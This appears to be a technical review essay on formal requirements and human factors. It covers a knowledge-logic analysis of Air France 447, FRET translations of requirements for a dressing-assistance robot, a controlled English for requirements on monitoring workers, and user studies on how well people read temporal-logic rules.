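The assumption about action matters more. Ahrenbach writes that the only explanation for the nose-up inputs is that the pilot thought the aircraft was in normal law. The BEA gives other possible explanations. The pilot may have feared that the aircraft was going too fast, followed the flight director, or remembered a pitch angle from the stall drill for take-off. He also kept making nose-up inputs after saying that the speed display was not good. Under Ahrenbach's axioms, a pilot who knows that the readings are wrong knows that s is false and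 does not pull up. Either the pilot was using a different safety condition, or people sometimes act without believing that the action meets the condition.

Ahrenbach also proved more generally that any pilot who takes an unsafe action lacks negative introspection about the action's safety condition. The same steps apply to two other crashes in the paper, Copa flight 201 and Asiana flight 214. The logic would also imply this about a pilot who broke a rule on purpose, so the diagnosis of ignorance comes from the axioms, not from evidence about a particular crew.

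The axioms do lead to two requirements for a cockpit:

$$\neg s \rightarrow K\,\neg K\,s \qquad\qquad \neg s \rightarrow K\,\neg s$$

The requirement on the left says that when an action is unsafe, the pilot must know that they don't know it is safe. The one on the right is stronger, since the pilot must know that the action is unsafe. The weaker requirement is enough to stop the action, because a pilot who knows that they don't know the action is safe cannot believe that it is. A cockpit could meet this requirement by displaying a message that the airspeeds are unreliable, without working out the true speed.

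Ahrenbach proposes software that detects unsafe inputs, infers which readings the pilot has missed, and dims everything else until the pilot corrects the input. The BEA's account supports reducing distractions, since a different alarm sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. But the software would have to infer the pilot's belief correctly. If the pilot pulled up because he feared excessive speed, highlighting the words "alternate law" would not have corrected the mistake.

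### When the machine and the mental model differ

*Mode confusion* is a mismatch between what a machine is doing and the operator's mental model of it. The definition that Wang and Pinto report compares two processes. One is the machine's safety-relevant behaviour as the operator senses it, and the other is the operator's mental model of that behaviour. For each process, a *failure* is a sequence of events together with events that the process may refuse afterwards. The operator is free of mode confusion if

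$$\text{failures}(\text{machine as sensed}) \subseteq \text{failures}(\text{mental model})$$

This means that the machine never does anything the operator thinks impossible, and never refuses anything the operator thinks it must accept. For example, a pilot may believe that an A330 cannot stall. In alternate law the aircraft can produce the sequence "pilot pulls back, stall warning sounds", which is not in this pilot's model. Another such sequence is "pilot lowers the nose, stall warning starts", which would surprise almost any pilot.

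Wang and Pinto note that extracting an accurate mental model from a person remains difficult. Some researchers avoid the problem by analysing only the machine, for example by searching for every unexpected input that can trigger a particular autopilot mode. A designer can do something similar with K, by requiring the display to reveal the mode:

$$G(\text{alternate law} \rightarrow K_{\text{pilot}}\,\text{alternate law})$$

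A model checker can test this formula without any data about pilots if "the pilot cannot tell two situations apart" means that the cockpit displays are identical in both. The A330 appears to satisfy it. The BEA says that the main display should have shown symbols for the lost protections, and the co-pilot who was not flying read out the change to alternate law within about 20 seconds. But the pilot flying may not have taken it in, and K defined this way requires only that the information be available.

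A requirement that links two agents would have been more useful:

$$G(K_{\text{computer}}\,\text{speeds rejected} \rightarrow K_{\text{pilot}}\,\text{speeds rejected})$$

Whenever the flight computers have rejected the airspeed measurements, the displays must let the pilot know. The A330 had no message for this, so although its computers had detected the problem, the messages listed only consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. The BEA recommended that regulators study a dedicated warning.

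The silent stall warning needs no knowledge operator at all. In LTL the requirement is

$$G\big((\text{airborne} \wedge \text{stall}) \rightarrow \text{warning}\big)$$

and the A330's design violates it below 60 knots. Meeting it is harder than writing it, because at those speeds the computers do not trust the readings from which they would detect a stall. If they used the readings anyway, they might raise false alarms, and the BEA found that other crews had already tended to treat brief stall warnings as spurious.

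### Writing the requirement before the accident

The researchers who reconstructed flight 447 knew how it ended, so they knew to model the Pitot probes and a warning that cuts out at low speed, and to ask about stalls. A designer in the 1990s would have had to choose those details from among thousands of others. *Example of a Complementary Use of Model Checking and Agent-Based Simulation* also works backwards from a known event, an incident on Tarom flight 381 in which an Airbus's automatic speed protection surprised the pilots. It combines the two methods because model checking alone has difficulty with such systems.

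Still, the silent warning followed from a rule in the aircraft's software, and a designer could check any airliner for a stall without a warning, with no hindsight about the crew. Rushby, in *Analyzing Cockpit Interfaces Using Formal Methods*, uses a simple example from the autopilot of a widely used aircraft to show how this kind of analysis can expose potential problems. In a fair test of the knowledge logics, researchers would similarly model a cockpit from its design documents, list the situations the formulas flag, and check whether pilots in a simulator make mistakes more often in those situations than in others. Neither reconstruction included such a test.

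No analysis of the software, however, could have predicted that the crew would fail to respond to 54 seconds of warning. The aircraft's safety case assumed that pilots who lost their airspeed readings would keep control, diagnose the fault quickly and apply the right procedure, so the certification authorities classed the loss of readings as "major". Earlier flights already gave reason to doubt this assumption, since the BEA found that crews in other losses of airspeed in cruise had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. After the accident, test pilots from the European regulator tried multiple probe blockages in an Airbus simulator and confirmed the rating. The BEA replied that the accident had not borne out the rating's assumptions about pilots' behaviour, and asked for more evidence from flights in service.

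## A robot that helps people dress: 146 requirements in structured English

Safety engineers usually have no accident to work back from, so they start by listing what could go wrong. *Safety Assessment Review of a Dressing Assistance Robot* (Delgado Bellamy, Chance and colleagues, 2021) does this for a two-armed robot that helps people into jackets, shoes or surgical gowns. It lists 41 hazards that begin with a user error and 105 that begin with a robot error. The users may be older people with memory or mobility problems, who can move or speak unpredictably. The robot has to touch them, so engineers cannot forbid contact. An emergency stop, which safety rules often recommend, could hurt someone who is halfway into a sleeve.

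Hazel Taylor and colleagues then derived 146 requirements in plain English from these hazards. Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, translated them all into a formal notation that engineers had already used for an aircraft engine, a lung ventilator and robots. They did not extend the notation to cover people, so the translation tests how much of a task in which a robot works closely with a person can be expressed in a notation designed for machines.

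### A sentence with seven fields

The notation belongs to FRET (Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool), which NASA's Ames Research Center developed. An engineer types a requirement in a restricted form of English called FRETish, and FRET translates it into temporal logic. Etumi, Taylor and Farrell (2025), in *Towards A Catalogue of Requirement Patterns for Space Robotic Missions*, give an example that fills all seven fields:

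| Field | Example | What it fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | in FailSafe mode | The mode in which the requirement applies |
| Condition | if errorObserved | The event that triggers it |
| Component | Robot | Who must comply |
| Shall | shall | Marks the sentence as a requirement |
| Probability | with probability ≥ 0.99 | How reliably the response must come |
| Timing | immediately | When it must come |
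| Response | satisfy navigateToSafeArea | What must be true |

Only the component, "shall" and the response are compulsory. If the engineer leaves out the timing, even by mistake, FRET defaults to "eventually", which sets no deadline.

Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2025) explain in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* why they put the new probability field after the condition. A requirement with the probability at the front can hold merely because its condition is rarely met. For example, the requirement might be that, with probability at least 0.9, the driver takes control within 10 seconds of every request made during a drive. If only one drive in a hundred includes a request, the other 99 satisfy the requirement automatically, so it holds even if drivers never respond. When the probability comes after the condition, it applies only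 to the moments when the car has made a request.

### One hazard, from English to logic

One of the hazards is that the user gets in the way of the robot's arm. The hazard analysis recommended that the robot track the user's position, alert the user at a set boundary "and/or" provide an emergency stop. Chakraborty and colleagues split this into three requirements. The robot must pause and remind the user to keep still if a collision is possible, alert a user who moves out of its operating range, and make an emergency stop when it detects a collision risk. In FRETish, the requirement to pause is:

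`When potentialCollisionDetected Robot shall immediately satisfy trajectoryPaused & userReminderIssued`

FRET translates a sentence of this form into

$$G\big((\neg\text{detected} \wedge X\,\text{detected}) \rightarrow X\,(\text{paused} \wedge \text{reminded})\big) \;\wedge\; \big(\text{detected} \rightarrow (\text{paused} \wedge \text{reminded})\big)$$

The part before the middle "and" requires the robot to have paused and issued the reminder at every moment when "detected" changes from false to true. The rest covers the case where the robot detects a possible collision at the start.

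The formula applies only at the moment of detection, so one step later the robot may start moving again even if the user is still in the way. In FRETish, "when", "if" and "upon" refer to the moment a condition becomes true, and "whenever" refers to every moment at which it is true. With "whenever", the formula would be $G(\text{detected} \rightarrow (\text{paused} \wedge \text{reminded}))$, which keeps the robot still for as long as the danger lasts. It might also make the robot repeat its reminder at every step, so the pause and the reminder would be better in separate sentences. The requirement to stop when the robot loses track of the user also begins with "upon", so unless another requirement keeps the arm still, the robot may move while it does not know where the user is.

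### What 146 requirements became

Some of the English requirements contained several duties, and some that came from different hazards were identical. For example, the hazard that the user moves while the robot's gripper is close by led to the same sentence about pausing as another hazard did. Splitting the first kind and merging the second turned the 146 requirements into 117 distinct FRETish sentences.

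Of these, 44 use "immediately", 38 use "before", 15 use "always" and 10 use "within". Earlier studies with FRET mostly used "eventually", "always" and "at the next timepoint". The difference makes sense for a robot that has to react to a person's movements and check with them before continuing.

Chakraborty and colleagues explain that "immediately" means at the same logical instant as the trigger, which does not guarantee zero physical delay. The model moves in steps, and the requirement holds if the robot has stopped by the end of the step in which it lost track of the user. If a step lasts half a second and the arm moves at 20 centimetres a second, the arm can travel 10 centimetres and still stop "immediately". Only the 10 sentences with "within" put a time limit on the response. For the 44 with "immediately", someone still has to choose the length of a step, measure how long the arm takes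 to stop, and compare the two.

"Before" is also weaker than it sounds. The robot must ensure that the dressing task is complete only when it has been performed correctly, which in FRETish is:

`Robot shall before dressing_complete satisfy correct_dressing_performed`

Under FRET's formula, "complete" can't become true unless "correct" was true at some earlier moment. A robot that never finishes satisfies the formula. So does one that gets the jacket on properly, lets it slip off one shoulder, and then declares the task complete. The formula also doesn't specify who or what judges whether the dressing is correct. In Delgado Bellamy and colleagues' scenario, the user ends the task by confirming it aloud, but the value of "correct" could equally come from a camera.

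### The user's part in the requirement

In several translations the user's role shrinks or disappears. One English requirement has the robot listen for the user's speech while it gives audio feedback, and another has it stop the feedback when the user speaks. Both became the same FRETish sentence, which has the robot stop its feedback when it detects speech. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that the duty to listen has disappeared. A robot that switches off its microphone whenever it talks satisfies the sentence because it detects no speech, even if the user is telling it to stop. The takeover formula had the same loophole when the driver was late.

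FRETish can express the missing requirement to detect speech, because the collection already has a similar one for collisions. Whenever a collision is possible, the robot must detect it with a probability of at least 0.9. Another sentence could require that whenever the user speaks, the robot detects it with some minimum probability.

Another English requirement requires the robot to check twice that it has found the right garment, using its sensors and asking the user. The FRETish sentence requires only that "internal validation" has passed before the robot confirms the garment. The robot therefore never has to ask the user unless its builder includes the user's answer in that validation.

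A requirement about garments that cannot be moved was meant to avoid "prolonged waiting". In FRETish, it became two sentences. The first requires the robot to pause if the task fails or exceeds its time limit. The second requires it to notify the user and request input before it continues. Neither requires it to receive input, so it may ask a question and carry on at the next step. It may also stay paused for good, which could leave the user with one arm in a jacket. The United Nations rules for cars, by contrast, specify what the car does if the driver never answers.

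### How long is "timely"?

FRETish has no word for "timely" or "high accuracy", so the translators had to replace such terms with numbers. A specialist in robot dressing supplied the numbers, based on experience from laboratory experiments. "Timely" became 30 seconds in some requirements and 5 ticks (steps of the model) in another. Over 10 weeks, the team spent about 10 hours with the specialist clarifying vague requirements, or about four minutes for each of the 146. They did not record how many points needed clarifying or how much the answers changed the formulas.

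One of the requirements with a 30-second limit is that the robot applies corrective action once it becomes necessary. The condition "corrective action required" covers both a jacket that hangs crooked, where 30 seconds may be fine, and a sleeve pulling on a stiff shoulder, where it is far too long. A designer could give each problem its own name and limit, but somebody would have to find out how long a person can safely or comfortably wait in each case. The 2021 hazard analysis already listed one limit on delay, requiring the robot to respond to voice commands in under a second.

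"High accuracy" became 0.9, in the sentence about detecting possible collisions. FRET's formula for it is

$$P_{\geq 1}\big(G(\text{possible collision} \rightarrow P_{\geq 0.9}(\text{detected}))\big)$$

At any moment when a collision is possible, the robot may therefore miss it one time in ten. The formula also does not limit false alarms, which accuracy would normally take into account. A robot that always reports a possible collision satisfies the formula, but under the sentence about pausing it would hardly be able to move.

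Delgado Bellamy and colleagues treated false alarms as a hazard. They graded hazards by severity and included a level called "annoyance" for robot errors that injure nobody but leave the user waiting or distracted. They warned that such errors can reduce the user's trust in the robot over time. They also suggested counting how often the robot repeats an action, because repetition can do harm that a single action does not, as when frequent help could make the user dependent on it. None of FRETish's ten timing options counts repetitions, so a designer would have to add a counter to the model, as with limits on an air traffic controller's workload.

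### Checking the sentences against one another

FRET can also check whether a set of requirements is realisable. Chakraborty and colleagues checked each category of requirement separately, so the check could not find conflicts between, for example, a safety requirement and one about communication. The checking program crashed on one group of safety requirements and ran out of time on two others.

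Most of the failures occurred at the first moment of a run, because the requirements do not specify the initial state. For instance, if the checker allows "dressing complete" to be true at the start, the requirement that correct dressing come before completion fails before the robot moves. The designer has to add an assumption that the user is not yet dressed. Chakraborty and colleagues found such gaps in four of the six categories and left the repair for later.

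The checker also found a real conflict, between these requirements:

- Whenever a command is ambiguous or risky, the robot must confirm it immediately.
- Whenever a spoken command is incomplete, the robot must, with probability above 0.9, use more than one means of communication before confirming it.
- The same applies whenever background noise drowns out the user.

If a user asks for "the blue" and trails off, the command is both ambiguous and incomplete. The requirements then conflict, because the robot must confirm the command immediately but must also wait to confirm it until it has used a second means of communication.

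Chakraborty and colleagues propose changing the rule for ambiguous or risky commands so that the robot must use several means of communication before confirming. They ran the check again but do not report the result. These three sentences no longer contradict one another, because a robot that never confirms anything satisfies all of them. This is also a weakness, because the original rule required the robot to confirm a doubtful command with the user, whereas the new one only limits when it may do so. A further sentence would have to require the robot to eventually confirm the command or drop it.

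The checker ignores probabilities, so it treated "with probability above 0.9" as "always". This is stricter than the requirement, so the checker can report conflicts that do not exist. This conflict is real, because a robot that immediately confirms every ambiguous command would break the rule about incomplete commands every time the two coincide, which is far more often than one time in ten.

### What the collection leaves out

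The team translated every requirement into FRETish, but this is limited evidence that the language can capture what they mean. FRETish accepts any name as a condition or a response, so an engineer can replace a difficult phrase with a name and put off defining it. A better test is to check which kinds of requirement the collection contains, using the taxonomy by Mavridou and colleagues, which sorts human-robot teamwork requirements into six categories. They built it from the 361 requirements mentioned earlier, then tried it on another 448 from 19 sources in fields such as healthcare, manufacturing and emergency response. Two researchers sorted the second set independently and agreed on 94% of it.

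| Category | What it covers | First set (361) | Second set (448) | Dressing robot (146) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information sharing and awareness | Status and data for people and robots | 15.5% | 15.6% | 7.5% |
| Control and coordination | Who does what, and in which mode | 16.3% | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Communication and decision support | Advice, explanations and alerts | 27.7% | 29.2% | 28.8% |
| Safety and risk mitigation | Preventing harm and handling failures | 16.9% | 13.4% | 32.9% |
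| Team performance monitoring | Tracking how people and robots are doing | 2.5% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Team capabilities and authority | Basic abilities, and the person's power to override | 21.1% | 23.2% | 23.3% |

Requirements about a person's workload or fatigue belong mainly under team performance monitoring, which contains only one of the 146 dressing requirements. It is also the smallest category in both of the other sets, and none of the 62 requirements for social and service robots falls into it. Mavridou and colleagues interviewed five specialists, who all considered monitoring people essential but difficult. They thought a robot could measure physical performance but would struggle to assess what a person understands or intends.

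A US aviation standard recommends that automation give the most help when the user's workload is highest. Mavridou and colleagues put this under capabilities, so the category count slightly understates the interest in workload. The recommendation is easy to write in FRETish as "whenever workload is high, Robot shall immediately satisfy more help", but "workload is high" is only a name until someone chooses an instrument to measure workload and a threshold for "high".

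The dressing requirements cover the user's body much better than the user's mind. They refer to the user's position, posture, movements and speech, which cameras and microphones can detect. Several requirements about posture changes come in pairs, one for how the robot adapts and one for how it guides the user. None of the requirements that Chakraborty and colleagues print mentions pain, tiredness, confusion or trust, although the hazard analysis covers confusion and loss of trust.

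The existing language can therefore express most of what the robot must do for the user's safety, such as stopping, warning, asking and waiting, in a given order or by a given time. It can name the user's state but cannot define it. The 146 requirements do not prove that a richer language is necessary, because nobody tried and failed to write the missing ones. The 146 came from a hazard analysis built around the steps of the dressing task, which favours requirements about what the robot does at each step.

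### Who has to comply

FRET accepts any name in FRETish's component field, so the user could go there. For example, `User shall always satisfy still` is a valid sentence. But every FRETish sentence that Chakraborty and colleagues print has "Robot" in this field. When the English requirement is for the robot to remind the user to remain still, the formula requires the robot to issue a reminder, and the user may ignore it without violating any requirement.

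This is sensible for a dressing robot, because the designer has to plan for the hazard of a user who moves. A requirement that binds the user would in practice be an assumption, like assuming that a driver always takes control within 10 seconds. Requirements on people make more sense for trained teams. The taxonomy has a subcategory for requirements about people's own conduct or what they need in order to do their part. It holds 12 of the 361 requirements and 17 of the 448, and 13 of those 17 come from emergency and first response.

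The second set's 448 requirements also include only one about recovering from a failure, three about starting or restarting the system, and four about overriding it or shutting it down. Mavridou and colleagues conclude that these subjects are underspecified in practice. The dressing collection does have a recovery procedure, in which the robot pauses and asks the user before continuing, and it recurs in at least five requirements. FRET did not let the translators define this procedure once and reuse it, so they had to correct every copy whenever they clarified a detail.

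### Patterns for people

Engineers can avoid some of these mistakes by starting from a tested pattern, a sentence with blanks to fill in. Most existing patterns describe machines. Etumi and colleagues collected 116 requirements for space robots from 14 sources and added five patterns to an existing catalogue. The new patterns cover mission phases, sending data, reconnecting, staying inside a boundary and keeping out of a zone. The English requirements, like those in the dressing collection, often omitted timing, so the researchers inferred it from their understanding of the missions.

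One of their requirements does involve people. On Astrobee, a free-flying robot that assists astronauts on the International Space Station, a blue light shows the crew that the microphone is on. The FRETish version requires the light to be on whenever the robot is in its recording mode. The robot can meet this requirement even if no one on board sees the light. To require that the crew know the microphone is on, a designer would need the knowledge operator from the last section and a model of what each crew member can see.

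Some recent work starts from the interaction between person and robot. Chakraborty and colleagues cite two examples from 2025: a set of patterns by Taylor and others for when and how a robot should explain itself, and RoboScene, a notation for drawing scenes between people and robots that can be formally verified. An explanation, like a warning light, is something the robot provides, so a formula about it can hold even when the user has not understood the explanation.

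For discomfort, a designer can ask the user instead of trying to sense it. *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing* (2025) describes a robot that slows down in response to the user's feedback about discomfort or pain and abandons the task if necessary. When the garment snags, the robot either asks the user for help through a chatbot or adjusts its own path. The rule about discomfort fits into FRETish without any new operator:

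`Whenever discomfort_reported Robot shall immediately satisfy speed_reduced`

A microphone can detect the condition, so the requirement does not depend on measuring pain. But it does not protect a user who is in pain and says nothing, which is a particular risk with people who have memory problems or difficulty speaking. For them, the designer still needs to estimate pain from force sensors, facial expression or posture, and needs evidence of how often that estimate is wrong.

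## Requirements for monitoring workers, and whether people can read formal rules

Any requirement on a person's state or position means that someone has to be measured, often for as long as they work. A robot that estimates pain from its user's face or posture has to keep monitoring the user. The United Nations rules require an automated car to monitor its driver for blinks and head movements. Estimating trust requires a log of every takeover. Chen and colleagues estimated operators' stress using heart rate and skin conductance. A limit on task load needs the least new data, because the software already records which tasks it assigned, but the same log shows how fast each operator works.

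Employers can use safety data for other purposes. *HM-Req* (Pfister, Breu and Vierhauser, 2026) describes an assembly task in which a machine tracks the operator's position to avoid collisions. The tracking data could also show that the operator moves inefficiently or pauses often, and in an extreme case the operator could lose their job over it. Pfister and colleagues developed a restricted form of English for writing monitoring requirements, and a prototype tool that compares what the affected people value.

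### A controlled English for monitoring

The researchers started with 1,596 requirements from five public datasets, in fields such as smart homes for older people and health care reporting. They selected the 117 that required continuously collecting data about people's activities, such as detecting when someone uses the shower, and excluded others, such as a rule that ratings run from 1 to 10. They used 92 to build the language and kept 25 for testing.

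A program extracted the verbs from the 92 requirements and looked them up in VerbNet, a database that groups English verbs by the sentence structures they allow. The researchers discarded irrelevant verb classes, merged others and added two rules for verbs that VerbNet did not cover. This left 51 grammar rules covering 87 verbs. One rule allows "notify", "alert" or "inform", followed by the person to notify and, optionally, the topic.

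Their main example is a factory that tracks workers in areas where autonomous robots operate:

| Part of the sentence | Example |
|---|---|
| Condition | While a Shop_Floor_Worker "is working in dangerous areas" |
| Who must comply | the System |
| Modal verb | shall |
| Action | track where the worker is, using GPS |
| People affected or consulted | the worker, the manager and the product owner |

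In HM-Req, every requirement must end with a list of the people whom the monitoring may affect or who should help discuss it. FRETish, the structured English used for the dressing robot, has no such field. HM-Req's grammar can require the list but can't ensure that it is complete. The example omits a trade union, which many workplaces would want to consult about tracking.

### Freedom, authority and health

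Each person on the list then chooses a value from a set of 56 compiled by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and gives a short reason. In the example, the worker chooses freedom because they do not want to be identified while being tracked. The manager chooses authority, to find out who is accountable after an accident. The product owner chooses health, to protect the workers.

Schwartz's theory arranges values in a circle, with compatible values side by side and conflicting ones opposite each other. The tool measures the distance between two values on a flat map of this arrangement and rescales it to run from 0 (no conflict) to 1 (the greatest possible conflict). The worker and the manager score 0.55, which is in the top quarter of possible scores. The manager and the product owner score about 0.27.

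Pfister and colleagues intend the score only as a guide to which requirements people should discuss first, and call it a naive baseline. People may still disagree about a requirement with a low score, and one with a high score may still be acceptable. The distances are imprecise because the researchers did not have the data behind Schwartz's map.

A more basic limit is that the score depends only on the two chosen values, not on the requirement. If the factory stored workers' identities in a sealed file that the manager could open only after an accident, both people would get much of what they asked for. But they would still value freedom and authority, so the score would stay at 0.55. The score would also be 0.55 if the requirement were to film the changing rooms. Two people who choose the same value score 0, even if the worker thinks health calls for shorter shifts near the robots and the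 manager thinks it calls for more tracking.

The tool highlights each requirement according to the average score over all pairs of people, which can hide a minority's objection. With one worker and one manager, the average is 0.55. If the list also includes two other kinds of manager who choose authority, three of the six pairs score 0.55 and three score 0, so the average falls to about 0.28 even though the worker's objection has not changed.

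A distance between two people also does not show that one of them gives up privacy and the other gains information. Pfister and colleagues assume that stakeholders state their values together in workshops, but a worker may not want to choose freedom in front of a manager who has just chosen authority.

### What "while" leaves open

HM-Req's software checks the grammar of a sentence and exports it as data. It does not translate the sentence into temporal logic or interpret the free text in quotation marks, such as "is working in dangerous areas". One engineer or researcher who tried the language worried that the free text would limit automated analysis. Pfister and colleagues agreed that the grammar allows too much free text.

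A designer could supply a formal meaning. The most direct translation of the shop-floor sentence is

$$G(\text{danger} \rightarrow \text{tracked})$$

where "danger" means that the worker is in a dangerous area. A system that tracks the worker everywhere, all day, satisfies this formula. A worker who reads "while" as "only while" would expect a second one as well:

$$G(\text{tracked} \rightarrow \text{danger})$$

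Together, the two formulas raise the question of how the system finds out that the worker has entered a dangerous area. If GPS is its only source, the system has to track the worker before they enter, so no controller can meet both requirements. A gate that registers people as they enter and leave would make the requirements realisable and record much less, though it is still a form of monitoring.

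Neither formula restricts who sees the data. The knowledge operator K from the analysis of flight 447 can do this. For each area r outside the dangerous zone, a designer could require

$$G(\text{in}_r \rightarrow \neg K_{\text{manager}}\,\text{in}_r)$$

so that when the worker is in the canteen, the manager's screens do not reveal it. The logic's assumption of perfect reasoning was unrealistic for pilots under stress, but for privacy it errs on the safe side, because a real manager can deduce no more from the screens than a perfect reasoner could. However, a manager who is 99% sure that the worker is in the canteen does not count as knowing it. The formula also ignores anything outside the model, such as a window onto the canteen.

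A privacy rule would usually also set a deadline for deleting the data. STL can express a deadline easily, but HM-Req's grammar does not yet support timing phrases such as "during the night", so the deadline might have to be written as free text.

### How much the language can express

Pfister and colleagues tried to rewrite three sets of requirements that they had not used to build the language:

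| Test set | Requirements | Fully expressed | Partly expressed | Not expressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held back from the original five datasets | 25 | 19 | 6 | 0 |
| Other public datasets | 84 | 66 | 15 | 3 |
| Written for a drone system | 20 | 13 | 7 | 0 |

The headline figure, that the language captured about 96% of requirements, is for the second set and includes those it captured only partly. Some of the partial translations change what the system may do. For example, a requirement to count a user's steps "during the day" became one to track the steps every day. If the original meant daytime, the translation drops that limit.

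The drone test is weaker evidence about real requirements than the other two. The original drone requirements included none about monitoring people, so the researchers had a language model write 20, using the sentence template that HM-Req's grammar draws on. Two experts accepted ten, four needed minor edits, and the researchers replaced the other six.

Seventeen people, all researchers or software and requirements engineers, then answered a survey. All of them thought the language was at least slightly likely to be useful, and 16 agreed that it would be easy to learn. Yet when they wrote two requirements in it, several made mistakes, such as leaving out punctuation or putting free text where the grammar requires one of its verbs. Sixteen also thought the tool for comparing values would probably make conflicts easier to find. In the one follow-up interview, a researcher said their projects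 had never formally analysed such conflicts, and wanted the language to cover the feedback a system gives people. The survey included no shop-floor workers, so we can't tell from it whether the people being monitored would find the sentences clear or the tool fair.

### Sixty-two people check a robot's rules

Pfister and colleagues chose a controlled English partly because people without technical training can rarely use formal languages. If that is right, a worker could not check a formal version of the tracking rule. Researchers have tested this claim about formal languages with simple robots.

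Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, asked 62 adults to check rules written in signal temporal logic (STL). Most were volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also invited specialists in formal methods. Each participant saw 30 cases of a capture-the-flag game on a grid, in which the blue team had to reach a flag and bring it home without meeting a red player. The red players never moved. In each case, a set of rules constrained the blue team's movements, and the participant had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, some would lose, or no plan could obey them.

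Participants were right 45% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing would score 33%, but half of the rule sets were valid, so someone who answered "always a win" every time could expect to score 50%.

Participants more familiar with formal methods tended to score only slightly better (the correlation was 0.28), and scores varied widely among the 13 who rated themselves familiar. Those 13 were also very confident, and no less confident when they were wrong.

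The most worrying result for safety is that participants were biased towards approving rules. They were more often right than wrong about valid rules, but more often wrong than right about rules that allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may stop once they find one winning plan. To check the tracking rule, a worker has to do the opposite and think of an unwelcome system that still obeys it, such as one that also tracks people in the canteen.

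The researchers also presented the rules as a decision tree and as indented English with no symbols. Participants preferred the English version, but the format made no significant difference to their scores, so their difficulty went beyond reading the notation. HM-Req's sentence about dangerous areas has the same problem, since it is easy to read but permits tracking everywhere.

Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that called formal specifications interpretable to people. None of the 25 had tested this on anyone other than its authors.

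### Practice, translation and explanation

Making people work through examples before they answer might help. *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment in which 55 people had a simpler choice, between "valid" and "invalid". Before answering, two groups had to draw paths for the robot that obeyed the rules, either three winning paths for "valid" or one losing path for "invalid". For one of these groups, software also checked that each path obeyed the rules.

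| Group | Average score | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No paths required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Paths required, not checked | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Paths required and checked | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in score were not significant. Random guessing would score 50%, and Hurley and colleagues judged that accuracy of 60 to 70% would be unacceptable for most real uses. In the group whose paths nobody checked, 34% of the paths broke the rules they were supposed to illustrate. One participant found a good method, imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and seeing whether the rules would stop it. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could search for such awkward cases and show them to people.

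Another remedy is to translate the formula. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues measured how often people make mistakes when translating by hand. They used short formulas about systems with only three on/off features, such as coloured lights. The two groups below answered different questions, so the useful comparison is between tasks within a group.

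| Task | Wrong answers, researchers at a temporal logic symposium | Wrong answers, students new to LTL |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether a given run satisfies a formula | 8% | 20–27% |
| Describe a formula in English | 20% | 39–48% |
| Write a formula from an English sentence | 34% | 63–66% |

Some researchers and students wrote $F(\text{red} \wedge X\,G\,\neg\text{red})$ for "red is on exactly once". The formula requires red to be on at some point and off from the next step onward, but it also allows red to have been on earlier.

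*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a teaching program that automatically translates formulas into English using fixed patterns. When a formula fits none of the patterns, the program can produce sentences like "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", which the researchers call confusing.

Language models can explain formulas in fluent prose. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) has models write a formula and then briefly explain which part of the requirement each part of the formula represents. The paper also discusses ltl2timeline, a tool that draws a formula as a timeline. Its research questions cover how accurately and consistently the models translate, but not how well readers understand the explanations. A model that misreads a requirement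 may repeat the misreading in its explanation, so the explanation matches the formula and the reader doesn't notice the mistake.

People may need training to read even structured English. In *From Law to Gherkin* (2025), language models turned food-safety regulations into Gherkin, a structured English that software teams use to describe how a program should behave. The researchers recruited raters with a background in software engineering, because food-safety experts may lack the skills to evaluate it.

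### Judging examples instead of formulas

People do much better with a few fixed templates and something concrete to look at. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) presents a system for searching video clips of a simulated self-driving car. Users choose from menus how a clip should start and end and what should happen in between, and the software turns these choices into a temporal logic formula. After about ten minutes of training, 40 lay people matched such queries to clips and to English descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90% answered correctly, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. The task was easier than the one Siu and colleagues set, because participants only had to judge whether a clip matched a query, without considering everything a rule permits.

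*Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, by Prasad, Austen and colleagues, presents PICK, a tool that uses examples to check rules. PICK has a language model write several candidate formulas for the same English request. It then finds situations on which the candidates disagree and asks the user to accept or reject each situation. PICK discards any candidate that conflicts with two of the user's answers. If none remains, it reports this instead of returning a formula.

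The shop-floor rule shows why this can work. Suppose one candidate is $G(\text{danger} \rightarrow \text{tracked})$ and another also requires $G(\text{tracked} \rightarrow \text{danger})$. Only the first allows the GPS to record a worker's position while they eat lunch in the canteen. The worker can reject that situation without knowing any logic, and the rejection counts against the first candidate.

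In the researchers' experiments, novices using PICK on LTL did as well as people trained in the subject. Users also became significantly more accurate with access-control policies. These are rules about who may open which data, so they could cover the log of workers' locations. Using PICK took moderate effort. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) report in the lecture slides *Eventually, Understanding* that people with essentially no knowledge of LTL judged a median of 8 situations when there were three candidate formulas, and 13 when there were nine.

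This method gives a designer both a readable sentence and a precise rule. Workers and managers can discuss the sentence in HM-Req's English, a computer can check the formula, and the workers can judge situations to confirm that the sentence and formula match. But PICK chooses situations that distinguish the candidate formulas, so if every candidate lets the manager read the log, the workers may never get to judge whether that is acceptable unless one of them adds an example of it.

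The method also works only for languages in which a computer can compare two formulas and generate situations that satisfy one but not the other. This is possible in LTL, but no algorithm can do it for every formula in a logic as rich as PRTL\*, which has operators for belief and trust. Rules about probabilities are also an obstacle, because a worker can judge whether one recorded lunch break is acceptable, but a single shift cannot satisfy or violate a rule that lets the system wrongly classify a worker as tired at most one time in twenty.
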